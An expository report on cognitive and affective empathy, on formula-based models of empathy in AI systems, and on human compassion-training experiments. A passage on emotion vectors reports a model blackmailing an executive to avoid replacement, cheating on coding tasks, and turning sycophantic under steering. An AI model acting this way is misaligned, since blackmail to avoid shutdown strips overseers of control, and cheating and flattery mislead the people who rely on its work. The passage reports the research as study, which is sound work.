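# Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Design Options for AI Systems

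## What is the difference between understanding, sharing and caring about another's feelings?

Empathy is the usual English name for a group of capacities that let people know what others feel, come to feel it too, and respond to it. The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Before that, David Hume, Adam Smith and others used "sympathy" for much the same things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy*, current research merges two older traditions, an inquiry into how people know what is in another mind, which treated empathy as a kind of knowledge, and an inquiry into why people care for one another, which treated it as a kind of emotion. Using one word for both causes a good deal of confusion.

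Confusing understanding, sharing and caring now has practical consequences, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, talk with people who are ill, lonely or afraid. Designers have to decide whether such a system should work out what a user feels, have some internal counterpart of the feeling, or aim at the user's welfare. People often do all three at once, so it is easy to miss that each can occur without the others.

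Suppose a nurse is on night duty. A patient who is having surgery in the morning is awake and frightened. He grips the bed rail and asks, for the third time, how long the anaesthetic lasts.

### Understanding the feeling

The nurse may simply know that he is afraid. This is cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person thinks or feels without necessarily feeling it. Preckel and Kanske (2018) describe its product as abstract, propositional knowledge, the kind a nurse could write on a chart. She might get it from his hands, from the day shift's notes, or from knowing that people in his position tend to be afraid. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that the term may mislead, because many people take "empathy" to mean knowing a feeling somehow from the inside, and someone who infers sadness from a diagnosis of depression doesn't know it that way. That is a fair point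 about ordinary English, but the wider sense is well established in research.

Perspective-taking, the deliberate act of imagining another person's situation or state of mind, is one route to cognitive empathy. Many authors, including Preckel and Kanske, use the two terms interchangeably, along with "mentalizing" and "theory of mind". Separating perspective-taking from the knowledge it can produce makes it possible to ask what else it produces.

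Cognitive empathy does not guarantee good will. The philosopher Dan Zahavi defines empathy as a way of knowing others' experience, and he accepts that an expert torturer may therefore rely on it to work out what will hurt. *Into Your (S)Kin*, a paper on how to define empathy, quotes him on this point. Psychopathy is the familiar clinical example of understanding others' feelings without sharing them.

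### Sharing the feeling

The nurse may also become afraid along with him. Affective empathy is coming to share another person's feeling while knowing that it began with them. The most exact definition comes from De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, who reserve the plain word "empathy" for cases that meet four conditions:

1. The person is in an affective state, which is to say that she feels something.
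2. Her state is isomorphic to the other person's: it has the same form, fear for fear.
3. Observing or imagining the other person's state brought hers about.
4. She knows that the other person is the source of it.

The nurse meets all four conditions if her stomach tightens as she watches him and she knows whose fear it is. If she notes his fear but stays unmoved, she fails the first condition and has only understood him. If she feels sorry for him, she fails the second, since sorrow is not fear. The third condition excludes coincidence. If a fire alarm frightens them both, their states match, but neither has empathised with the other.

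Emotional contagion, which is catching another's feeling without registering that it is theirs, fails the fourth condition. De Vignemont and Singer give the example of a baby who cries because other babies are crying, and Singer and Klimecki-Lenz (2014), in *Empathy and compassion*, call contagion a precursor of empathy. Adults catch feelings too, as when a nurse picks up a patient's fear and leaves the bedside on edge. If she knows where the feeling came from, she can treat it as evidence about the patient. Otherwise, she will look for its cause in her own life and may wrongly blame something like the coffee she drank.

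De Vignemont and Singer leave open how closely the two feelings must match, because the evidence they reviewed was mixed. Most brain-imaging studies of pain found that observers showed activity in regions that process the unpleasantness of pain, but not in those that register its location in the body. However, a group using magnetic stimulation found a change specific to the muscle that observers had watched a needle enter. If it is enough for both feelings to be unpleasant, then feeling sorry for a frightened man meets the definition's second condition, and sharing a feeling becomes harder to distinguish from caring about it.

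Some psychologists do not require the two people's feelings to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that Martin Hoffman requires only that the empathizer's feeling be more congruent with the other person's situation than with the empathizer's own. If a nurse has seen a cheerful patient's bad scan results before he has, her dread on his behalf counts as empathy for Hoffman, but not for De Vignemont and Singer. Their stricter definition is more useful for comparing designs because it distinguishes a system that copies a feeling from one that responds to a situation.

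Sharing another person's feeling also requires having had a similar one. De Vignemont and Singer observe that someone who has never had vertigo can hardly share the fear of a person looking over a drop, and may have to rely on perspective-taking instead. They argue that when two people's experience overlaps, sharing a feeling lets the observer predict the other person's next action more quickly and precisely than understanding alone, because it engages the observer's own motives for action. This is a proposal from an opinion article, not an experimental result.

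### Caring about the person

Concern is a wish for another person's welfare. Psychologists call it empathic concern, compassion or sympathy, and often describe empathy as feeling *with* someone and concern as feeling *for* them. Malbois (2022), in *What is Sympathy?*, illustrates the difference with a friend who is about to go wingsuit flying. Sharing her feeling means being thrilled, while being concerned for her means worrying. Klimecki (2015) likewise describes compassion as an experience not shared with the other person.

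"Feeling for" is still vague, and Malbois tries to define it more precisely. She argues that an emotion is other-oriented when its *focus*, the person whose good makes the event matter, is someone else. A man might fear that his ex-partner will have an accident, but only because he needs someone to look after the children at the weekend. His fear is about his ex-partner, but its focus is himself. Similarly, two nurses may both worry that a patient will panic in the operating theatre, one because it would be terrible for him and the other because it would keep her past the end of her shift. Only the first nurse is concerned for him. This also explains why concern leads so readily to help, since she already wants things to go better for him.

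Empathic distress is a self-focused, unpleasant reaction to another's suffering that prompts a wish to escape it. Many psychologists call it "personal distress", which Klimecki notes means nearly the same. In his research, the psychologist Daniel Batson uses words such as "alarmed", "upset" and "troubled" as indicators of it. For example, a nurse may be upset at having to watch a patient who is afraid of the anaesthetic. She neither shares his fear nor feels bad for him, and the quickest way for her to feel better is to leave the room.

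De Vignemont and Singer hold that sharing someone's feeling is not enough to make a person help, because the feeling must first turn into sympathy and may instead turn into distress and withdrawal. Compassion training tries to steer people towards concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that concern may also arise without shared feeling, since a detached recognition that someone is in need might be enough. That possibility matters a great deal for machines, though the entry leaves the link between affective empathy and concern to further empirical research.

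Some researchers include concern in empathy. Zaki and colleagues (2016) count prosocial motivation, the desire to help, as a component of empathy alongside sharing and understanding. In practice, these states also occur together. A nurse can understand a patient, share his fear, care about him and want to leave, all within a minute, so a study that records only whether she stayed cannot show whether understanding, sharing or caring kept her there.

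### Two ways to imagine

Perspective-taking can mean two things. The nurse can imagine how this patient feels, given what he has told her, or she can imagine how she would feel in his bed. Batson and colleagues (1997), in *Perspective-Taking*, tested whether the difference matters. They played undergraduates a fake radio interview with a young woman in serious need. They asked a third of the students to remain objective, a third to imagine how she felt, and a third to imagine how they themselves would feel in her situation.

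Students who imagined how the woman in the recording felt came to feel concern, this report's term for the other-oriented feeling that Batson calls empathy. Students who imagined themselves in her place felt both concern and distress. Batson and colleagues took this to suggest that the two exercises produce different motives, but the emotions students felt after one recording do not show that those who imagined themselves in her place would have helped less. Batson later listed the two exercises separately in *These Things Called Empathy*, among eight phenomena that share the name.

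Imagining oneself in another person's place can also lead to error. A nurse with twenty years in operating theatres may picture herself calm on the trolley and conclude that the patient has little to fear.

### Two biases

Proximity bias means giving more weight to people who are near, similar or in one's own group than to others in equal need. A nurse with two equally frightened patients shows this bias if she sits longer with the one from her home town. De Vignemont and Singer list similarity and familiarity among the factors that may strengthen or weaken shared feeling, so shared feeling may contribute to proximity bias, but this isn't enough to show that it does.

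The identifiable-victim effect is the tendency to give more to one specific, described person than to people presented as a number. For example, a donor might give generously for one child's operation after seeing the child's name and photograph, but give less when the appeal is for four hundred children.

Both biases concern how people distribute help, so a machine could have them regardless of what it feels, if anything. A person's welfare weight is how much their good counts in a system's decision. Software that ranks patients for a follow-up call assigns such weights, if only implicitly. Either bias would lead it to give different weights to patients with equal needs.

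### "Affective empathy" in AI research

Readers who apply these definitions to the AI literature will soon misread some of it. Computer scientists have borrowed the words "cognitive" and "affective" to name things they can measure in a text system, and they disagree about which word applies to which thing.

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, gave four language models first-person accounts of emotional episodes, together with a description of the user's age, gender and culture. In the "affective empathy" task the model had to name the user's emotion, with any word that gave it away masked. In the "cognitive empathy" task it wrote a reply, which the researchers scored for emotional reaction, interpretation and exploration of the user's feelings. Accuracy on the affective task was between 0.12 and 0.18. A psychologist who read that the models had poor affective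 empathy would suppose that they shared little of the user's feeling. What they did was name the wrong emotion, which is a failure of *cognitive* empathy. (The models, among them GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-70B, are also old by now, and they could answer in any words they liked, which makes an exact match with the label harder.)

The misreading gets worse when the result concerns groups. Malik and colleagues report lower affective empathy for users from Confucian cultures than for any other group they tested, when the model knew nothing else about the user. This means that the emotion words the models predicted for those users had lower intensity scores in a dictionary of emotion terms, not that the models were colder toward them.

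Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, use the labels the other way round. They define cognitive empathy as representing the user's emotion and affective empathy as generating an appropriate reply. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It identified the right emotion out of ten in 63.6% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. A classifier using only which words the text contained reached 54.6%, so the words alone carried much of the information.

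They then compared the user's message and the model's reply with the direction in the activations that marks the user's emotion. Average similarity fell from 0.239 for the message to 0.125 for the reply. This fall may reflect appropriate replies rather than the loss of affective empathy that their labels suggest. The largest falls came with angry and furious users, and a good reply to a furious person is seldom furious. The prompt also told the model to act as a medical assistant, and a nurse who did her job well by answering a frightened patient calmly would score low on this measure too.

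In *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected 695 conversations in which 109 information workers rated the empathy of a language model's replies. Their scale links affective empathy to "affective understanding", the ability to sense the user's emotional state accurately, and they state that inner resonance is irrelevant. A high score therefore means users thought the system had recognised their emotion.

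| Work | What "affective" covers | What "cognitive" covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Naming the user's emotion | Writing a suitable reply |
| Bollepally and colleagues | Writing a suitable reply | Representing the user's emotion |
| Suh and colleagues | Recognising the user's emotion, as the user judges it | Grasping the user's perspective and intentions, as the user judges it |

None of these studies set out to test whether a model is in an affective state of its own, which is the first of De Vignemont and Singer's conditions, so a high or low "affective" score in any of them is no evidence about shared feeling. Psychologists also differ in how they use the term. A study of school bullying, *Analysis of the Emotional Dynamics Associated with the Affective, Cognitive, and Behavioral Dimensions of Empathy* (2026), reports that the psychologist Heyes applies "affective empathy"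 to an automatic response often called emotional contagion. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry advises readers to check how each study defines and measures empathy, which is even more important when the subject is a machine.

Anyone who builds an empathetic AI system has to decide whether it should model understanding of people's feelings, some counterpart of sharing them, concern for people's welfare, or a combination. Another question is whether a system that understands feelings without sharing them would avoid proximity bias and the identifiable-victim effect.

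## What would each form of empathy be inside an AI system?

Understanding, sharing and caring can each be a separate part of a system that makes decisions. Writing these parts as formulas makes it easier to see where a design could go wrong, and the formulas need only addition and multiplication. The first example is software that ranks hospital patients for a follow-up call.

### Four parts

In such software, cognitive empathy is an estimate. For each patient *i*, the program computes a number *E*ᵢ for how badly off that patient is:

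*E*ᵢ = *f*(evidence about person *i*)

The evidence might be a chart, a message or a tone of voice, and *f* might be a doctor's rule of thumb or a neural network. One number per person is crude, because a frightened patient and a grieving one need different things. A list with one number for each emotion would work the same way, and in both cases the estimate alone does not lead to any action.

Affective empathy is a coupling between the person's state and the system's own. Suppose the system has an internal quantity *D*, for distress, which it acts to keep low, much as a thermostat acts to keep a room near a set temperature. Part of *D* comes from the system's own affairs, such as a low battery. Call that part *D*₀. The rest follows other people:

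*D* = *D*₀ + Σ *c*ᵢ*E*ᵢ

Σ means "add up over everyone", and the coupling *c*ᵢ is how much *D* rises per unit of distress the system estimates in person *i*. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) gave simulated agents a drive of this form, with one partner and a coupling of 0.5, and rewarded an agent whenever its total fell.

This formula can meet most of De Vignemont and Singer's definition of empathy. If *D* has separate components for fear, grief and so on, the system's state can match the person's in form. The person's state also causes the system's state, through the estimate. If the system records how much of *D* came from each source, it has a counterpart to knowing whose feeling it is. A system that stores only the total is closer to emotional contagion, and might attribute a rise in *D* to its own battery when the cause was a patient's fear. But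 the definition also requires the empathizer to be in an affective state, and no formula can guarantee that. *D* is a number that a program works to lower, and having such a number does not establish that a system feels anything.

Concern is a welfare weight. The system predicts how much each available action *a* would benefit each person, multiplies each benefit by that person's weight *w*ᵢ, and takes the action with the highest total:

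*V*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*B*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *B*ᵢ(*a*) is the predicted benefit to person *i*, which depends on the estimate of that person's need. The sum does not include the system's own state. A weight captures only part of what people mean by a wish for someone's welfare, but it has the feature Malbois identified, since the outcome matters because of the other person's good. With a negative weight, the same formula describes Zahavi's torturer, whose estimates may be very accurate.

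Empathic wording is a fourth part. A system that talks to people has to compose a reply:

reply = *g*(message, instructions, anything else the system computes)

The function *g* can produce "I'm so sorry, that sounds terrifying" with any couplings and weights, just as a printed condolence card can contain words of sympathy without estimating anything.

People nevertheless judge the other parts by the wording. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) independently varied how much cognitive and affective empathy a chatbot's replies expressed, from minimal to maximal. More affective wording raised people's ratings of the chatbot's affective empathy and warmth. When affective wording was minimal, moderate cognitive wording also raised ratings of affective empathy, so people credited the chatbot with sharing their feelings when it had only shown understanding.

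Faces can have the same effect. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026), a review of empathy in robots and animated characters, describes a character called M-Path. Its facial expressions were enough for people to perceive affective empathy, and what it said added little. Designers in that field often divide an agent into perception, processing and expression. Lim and Yalçin hold that different levels of empathy depend on processing, but that both the older systems and today's language models concentrate on expression.

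### One person or eight

The difference between coupling and weighting appears as soon as a system has to choose between people. In an invented example, a fund can afford to help either one named person or eight unnamed people. All nine are in equal need, which the fund's software correctly estimates at 1 each, and help would remove that need entirely.

Suppose the software acts to lower its own distress. Its coupling is 1.0 for the named person, whose photograph and story are on file, and 0.1 for each of the eight others. Its distress about the nine people therefore starts at 1.0 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.8. Helping the named person would remove 1.0 and helping the eight would remove 0.8, so the software helps the named person. If it instead maximises welfare with a weight of 1 for everybody, helping the named person counts for 1 and helping the others counts for 8, so it helps the eight.

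| Action | Distress left in the coupled system | Benefit counted with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Help the named person | 0.8 | 1 |
| Help the eight | 1.0 | 8 |
| Stop processing all nine files | 0 | 0 |

As long as helping is the only way to lower distress, a coupling has exactly the same effect on the choice as a welfare weight of the same size. If the coupling for each unnamed person were above 0.125, the coupled system would also choose to help the eight. A welfare-maximising system with a weight of 1.0 for the one and 0.1 for each of the eight would help the one. The example therefore doesn't show that sharing feelings leads to bias and caring doesn't. The difference that matters for this choice is where the numbers come from. A designer can set welfare weights equal, but a coupling meant to imitate human feeling might take on whatever unevenness human feeling has, and experiments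 would have to measure how uneven that is.

The last row of the table shows a difference that equal numbers would not remove. The software cannot be distressed by a file it does not process. To put this in the formula, multiply each person's term by *a*ᵢ, which is 1 if the system attends to that person and 0 if it does not:

*D* = *D*₀ + Σ *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ*E*ᵢ

Closing all nine files reduces this distress to zero, so by the system's own standard it is better than helping anyone. The system is like the nurse who feels better once she has left the room. Raising the couplings does not solve the problem, because closing the files still reduces the total to zero, however large it was.

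For the welfare-maximising system, closing the files scores 0 because it benefits nobody. But a careless designer can bring the problem back by rewarding the system whenever its later estimates of need fall, since the system can then earn the reward by no longer collecting evidence. To prevent this, the objective has to refer to how people actually fare, and someone has to keep checking that independently of the system.

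### Equal weights and wrong estimates

Equal weights do not guarantee equal treatment either. In another invented case, the fund can help only one of two people, and it helps whoever has the greater estimated need. One lives nearby and has a need of 60, which the software estimates correctly. The other lives far away and has a need of 66, but the software's estimate is 15% too low:

66 × 0.85 = 56.1

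The software ranks the nearby person first because 60 is more than 56.1, although the distant person needs the help more. Any underestimate greater than about 9% would produce the same ranking. The software shows proximity bias even though it has no distress to lower and its weights are equal, so inspecting only the weights would not reveal the bias.

Such errors could easily arise, because the system may have less evidence about distant people, or its developers may have trained it mostly on text by people who describe their troubles differently. Malik and colleagues' models predicted milder emotion words for users from Confucian cultures, which was an error of this kind if those users felt as strongly as everyone else. A designer could compensate by giving the distant person a weight above 1.07, but only after measuring the error. The correction would become a bias if a later version of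 the software estimated both people's needs accurately.

Both formulas sum over a list of people, which someone or something has to draw up first. If the fund considers only those who write to it, and the eight unnamed people have never heard of it, the named person is the only candidate, so accurate estimates and equal weights make no difference to the outcome.

Bias can enter through selection (whose case the system considers), estimation (how badly off it takes them to be), and weighting (how much their good counts). A coupling that is stronger for some people than for others acts like an uneven weight. It can also affect selection, since a system that lowers its distress by closing cases gains most by closing the ones that distress it most. Removing the coupling eliminates these sources of bias, but it doesn't correct a faulty estimate or an incomplete list of cases.

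### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have looked for equivalents of these parts in existing language models. The easiest method is to give a model a test written for people. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested six small models and five large ones. One of their measures of cognitive empathy was the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, in which respondents identify the emotion a described situation would cause. For affective empathy, they used the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which respondents rate themselves.

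| | Emotional understanding (share correct) | Toronto Empathy Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.73 | 12.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.71 | 12 |
| Copilot | 0.59 | 0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.53 | 0 |
| Psychology students | 0.71 | about 44.5 |

The student figures come from earlier studies, with a different group of students for each test. All of the models are old by now, so the table doesn't show what current models can do, but the best of them already did as well as students at naming the likely emotion. Another test, of understanding white lies, double bluffs and the like, gives a less useful comparison because the best human group was 46 British eight-year-olds. They scored 2.51, while three models had perfect scores of 4.

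The affective scores are much harder to interpret. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a study of robots and other embodied agents, uses a similar questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, in which respondents rate statements such as "I often feel warm and caring toward less fortunate people" from 0 to 4. A person who answers 4 is reporting feelings they remember, perhaps inaccurately. A language model that answers 1 has produced a digit, which may well depend on how its developers decided it should describe itself. Five of the eleven models scored exactly 0 on the Toronto questionnaire, which looks more like a refusal to claim any feelings than extreme coldness. In terms of the formulas, the questionnaire tests what *g* produces when the subject is the system itself, and does not directly measure a coupling.

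The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Yu and colleagues. GPT-4's answers showed the same division between cognitive and affective empathy as human answers, though at a lower level overall, while a Llama-3 model's answers did not. Van Duijn and colleagues find it intuitive that models should be stronger on the cognitive side, but they warn that researchers designed these instruments for humans and have adapted them only superficially. Human ratings of a model's replies also have problems, since a review they cite found that raters tended to judge longer replies more empathetic regardless of content.

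Williams and Rosman conclude that high cognitive and low affective empathy lets a model give support without risk of emotional fatigue or bias. Their tests cannot establish the claim about bias, because none of them required a model to divide help between people. The software that put a need of 66 behind a need of 60 had no affective empathy, so low affective empathy does not rule out bias. Checking for bias would require direct tests of how models treat different people.

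### Inside the models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The evidence for estimates is fairly good. Bollepally and colleagues trained a probe to detect emotion from the activations of a small Llama model. The probe was most accurate about a third of the way through the model's layers. A probe that ignored most of the activations did nearly as well, so the information was spread widely. They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. While the model composed its reply, words that carried the emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as other words in the user's message. Both results are correlations. A probe can find information that a model never uses, and Bollepally and colleagues say that attention does not show what caused the reply.

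To test for causes, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, working at the AI company Anthropic on its own model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, without using the word itself. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result was an "emotion vector", a direction in the activations that represents that emotion. They could then measure how active each vector was at any point in a text, or add some of it to the activations and watch the model's behaviour change.

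The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user writes that they feel great, have just taken the painkiller Tylenol, and would like more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active, especially just before the reply. The user was not terrified, so this activity did not copy the user's feeling. It resembles the nurse's dread for the cheerful patient with the bad scan, which only Hoffman's definition counts as empathy. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the activity as the model's assessment of the situation.

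A system with separate estimates and couplings would need activations that distinguish "the user is afraid" from "I am afraid". Sofroniew and colleagues found that activations do this to some extent. Using dialogues in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, so activity along one implies almost nothing about activity along the other. However, neither set was specific to the user or to the Assistant, the character in whose name the model replies. The directions that represented the user's emotion on the user's turn represented the Assistant's on the Assistant's turn, and both sets also worked for two speakers called Person 1 and Person 2. The researchers found no representation that marked an emotion as the Assistant's own, though they could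 not rule one out.

They also tested whether the Assistant's state follows the user's. They wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one that would suit the reply, such as a user bored by a report or one who has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Across these prompts, the emotions active at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with those active just before the reply. The choice of prompts made a low correlation likely, and in another conversation the "happy" vector was active both in an excited user's message and in the reply. But if the two states were strongly coupled, the correlation should have been higher. The "loving" vector rose before the reply in all eight cases, whatever the user had expressed.

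That looks more like concern than like sharing, but there are two reasons for doubt. One is that the vector's activity just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, so the vector may be part of planning the wording. The other comes from an experiment with a user who believed that their paintings foretold disasters and was now afraid to paint. Normally the model politely suggested that these were coincidences. When the researchers added more of the "loving" vector, it told the user they might be painting with "extraordinary intuition" and encouraged the belief. A system that gave weight to the user's welfare would have become more careful, but the vector made the model more affectionate and less useful. Across a whole set of such tests, adding the vector increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and reducing the vector made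 replies harsher.

Emotion vectors affect what the model does as well as how it talks. When choosing between two activities, the model tended to prefer an activity if researchers had added the "blissful" vector to it and to avoid it if they had added "hostile". In a simulated company, an earlier version of the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a little of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero.

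In a different experiment, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. As they moved from suppressing the "desperate" vector to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In one example with the vector added, the model cheated while its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. This supports treating wording as a separate part of the system. A designer cannot tell whether a model is in a state like distress just by reading what it writes.

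The study does not fully cover coupling or weights. The distress *D* in the formulas lasts until something lowers it. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such a lasting emotional state and did not find one. They trained a probe to detect a character's hidden emotions, and it was right 76% of the time when chance was under 7%. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The vectors seem to track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The model may still retrieve emotions from earlier in the conversation when they are relevant, which could have some of the same effects as a lasting state.

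The study doesn't show welfare weights, or how much one person's good counts against another's, because it ranked activities rather than people. For example, being trusted with something important to someone ranked far above helping to defraud the elderly in the model's preferences. Measuring welfare weights requires choices between people.

### Does any of this involve feeling?

Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", which are patterns of behaviour like those of a person influenced by an emotion, caused by internal representations of emotion concepts. They say this does not imply subjective experience, and compare the model to an author writing a character. A novelist needs some grasp of terror to write a terrified character, and that grasp influences every line the character speaks, but the novelist need not be terrified. Similarly, the emotion vectors represent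 the emotions of the Assistant, the user and fictional characters. An active "terrified" vector is evidence that terror is relevant to the text, but it doesn't settle whether anything is terrified.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the term "functional emotions" claims too much. On their account, emotions have two functions, which are to interpret a situation and then to reorganise how a creature deals with it. Someone who becomes afraid notices threats more, decides faster and gets ready to run, and these changes are part of the fear. They accept that Claude does some interpreting, but argue that its emotion representations only alter the output, as any other feature of the context would, without narrowing attention, speeding up decisions or changing motivation.

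They also object that a fixed vector for an emotion such as fear looks more like the concept of that emotion than an instance of it, because in human brains the same emotion produces different patterns of activity on different occasions. This objection is weaker than the one about reorganisation, because Sofroniew and colleagues produced each vector by averaging over about 1,200 stories, which would give a single direction even if the individual cases varied widely.

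The objection about reorganisation is harder to answer, though it rests on how language models are built and not on a measurement. A model performs the same sequence of operations for every word, so no process can speed up as a frightened person's decisions do. But how much attention it gives to each part of a text depends on what the text contains. Researchers could add the "afraid" vector and measure whether the model gives more attention to threats, and whether the change lasts after the frightening passage. Bollepally and colleagues measured extra attention to emotional words, but this does not settle the question because they did not alter the emotion representations to see whether attention changed.

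Goldenberg and Gross say that if a model's emotion representations did reorganise its processing in a sustained way, they would be ready to say that it has emotions. They mean functional emotions, for which they require neither a body nor conscious feeling. Even if a model met their test, it would therefore remain an open question whether it felt anything when a user was afraid.

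## What does compassion training show about separating distress from concern?

Because people feel both distress and concern, psychologists can test whether the two lead to different behaviour. Batson did this in the 1980s by giving people a chance to walk away from someone who was suffering. Other researchers later trained people to feel more concern and tested how this affected their unpleasant feelings.

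### Batson's escape experiments

In an experiment that Batson and colleagues published in 1983, each participant watched, on what looked like closed-circuit television, another student named Elaine or Charlie working on a task while receiving electric shocks and visibly struggling to bear them. The shocks were not real. Participants reported what they felt, and the experimenter then asked whether they would take the remaining shocks in the student's place.

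The researchers varied how easy it was to leave. They told some participants that they only had to watch the first rounds, so anyone who refused to help could go. The others would have to keep watching if they refused. The participants' choices tended to follow this pattern:

| Main feeling | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Leave | Help |
| Concern | Help | Help |

*Distress and empathy*, a 1987 review of this research, explains the pattern by what each feeling makes a person want. Distressed participants could end their own discomfort by taking the shocks, but leaving would also end it and would hurt less. Concerned participants seem to want Elaine's suffering to end, which leaving would not achieve.

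Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate this way of inferring motives with an example about two colleagues. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, who is well off, and he wonders whether she likes him or just wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets and she invites John instead. Frank can now be fairly sure she wanted the concert, because she lost interest in him once she could go without him. Likewise, someone who helps only to relieve their own distress will stop helping once there is an easier way to relieve it. The distressed participants behaved like the invented charity software that could lower its own distress by closing its files.

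One weakness of the 1983 experiment is that the researchers did not control who felt distress and who felt concern. People who report mostly concern may be kinder or more dutiful than people who report mostly distress. In a 1981 experiment, Batson and colleagues avoided this problem by inducing concern themselves. They told some of the female participants that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and most of those women helped even when they could easily leave.

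Concerned participants may also have helped Elaine because they expected to feel guilty after leaving her. Batson and Shaw count the wish to avoid guilt and shame as a selfish motive, separate from the wish to stop an unpleasant experience. The escape experiments therefore don't rule out every selfish explanation, but they are good evidence that concerned people don't help merely to stop watching. They also show that distress and concern predict different behaviour when leaving is easy.

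### Training empathy first and compassion second

If distress and concern are separable, it should be possible to train one without the other. Klimecki, Leiberg, Ricard and Singer tried this with 25 women in *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (2013). They first trained the women to share other people's suffering, then trained them in compassion. A control group of 28 women learned a memory technique instead.

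Klimecki and Singer describe the training in *The Compassionate Brain* (2017). Each stage began with a full day of teaching, followed by about a week of one-hour evening sessions and practice at home. In the empathy stage, the women pictured a series of people and tried to feel their suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain". In the compassion stage, they directed kindness and good wishes towards people, including those who were suffering. This stage built on loving-kindness meditation, a Buddhist practice in which people silently repeat phrases such as "May you be happy", first for someone they are fond of and eventually for all beings.

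The control group spent both stages on the method of loci, in which people memorise a list by picturing each item at a point along a familiar route. The women learned a route through Zurich and, to remember "milk", might imagine the airport flooded with it. This gave them just as much teaching and visualisation practice, without the emotional content.

All the women watched short videos in a brain scanner before the training, after the first stage and after the second. Half of the videos showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and half showed everyday activities such as walking or talking. The researchers had developed this task for an earlier experiment, which used silent clips of 10 to 18 seconds. After each video, the women rated how much empathy, positive feeling and negative feeling they had experienced. They saw new videos each time so that they could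 not get used to particular scenes.

After a week of empathy training, in which they practised sharing pain, the women reported more empathy and more negative feeling. Negative feeling also increased for the everyday videos. After the compassion training, negative feeling returned to its original level and positive feeling rose for both kinds of video. The memory training did not increase negative feeling.

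The scans also differed between the two stages. Empathy training increased activity in the anterior insula and the anterior midcingulate cortex, which are active both when people are in pain and when they watch others in pain. Compassion training increased activity in the ventral striatum, the pregenual anterior cingulate cortex and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a network that did not overlap with the first two regions. Klimecki and Singer link regions like these three to reward, affiliation and care. They conclude that compassion training can counteract the harm of sharing too much suffering, which may lead to exhaustion and burnout if prolonged.

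The earlier experiment, by Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, in *Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training*, tested compassion training on its own. It compared 28 women who trained in compassion with 30 who trained in memory. The researchers expected compassion training to increase positive feeling and reduce negative feeling. Positive feeling rose, including in response to videos of people in distress, but negative feeling stayed about the same. Klimecki and Singer take this to mean that a compassionate person does not turn away from suffering.

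This also distinguishes compassion from other ways of coping. Klimecki and Singer describe a study in which long-term meditators watched the same kind of video while either meditating on compassion or reappraising what they saw, which means thinking about it differently to make it less upsetting. Reappraisal reduced negative feelings the most, while compassion increased positive feelings the most. A nurse who only wanted to be less upset would therefore do better to reappraise, but the study doesn't show which method would help her patients more.

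### How strong is the evidence?

All 25 women trained in empathy first and compassion second. The researchers chose this order to see whether compassion could undo the effects of sharing pain, but it leaves another explanation for the fall in negative feeling. The women had spent a week telling themselves "I feel your suffering", and their negative feeling might have returned to normal once they stopped, even without compassion training. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed another group that trained in empathy and then did something neutral, such as memory exercises. The alternative explanation is more plausible because compassion training alone did not reduce negative feeling in the earlier experiment. The evidence for a rise in positive feeling is stronger, because it occurred in both experiments.

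*A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* (Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017) classes the two-stage study as non-randomised, so the two groups may also have differed from the start. For example, the women in the emotional training may have been more interested in becoming compassionate than the women in the memory group. The researchers recruited only women because earlier brain studies had found sex differences in social emotions, so the results may not hold for men.

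The groups were also small, with 25 people in one and 28 in the other. An ordinary comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it.

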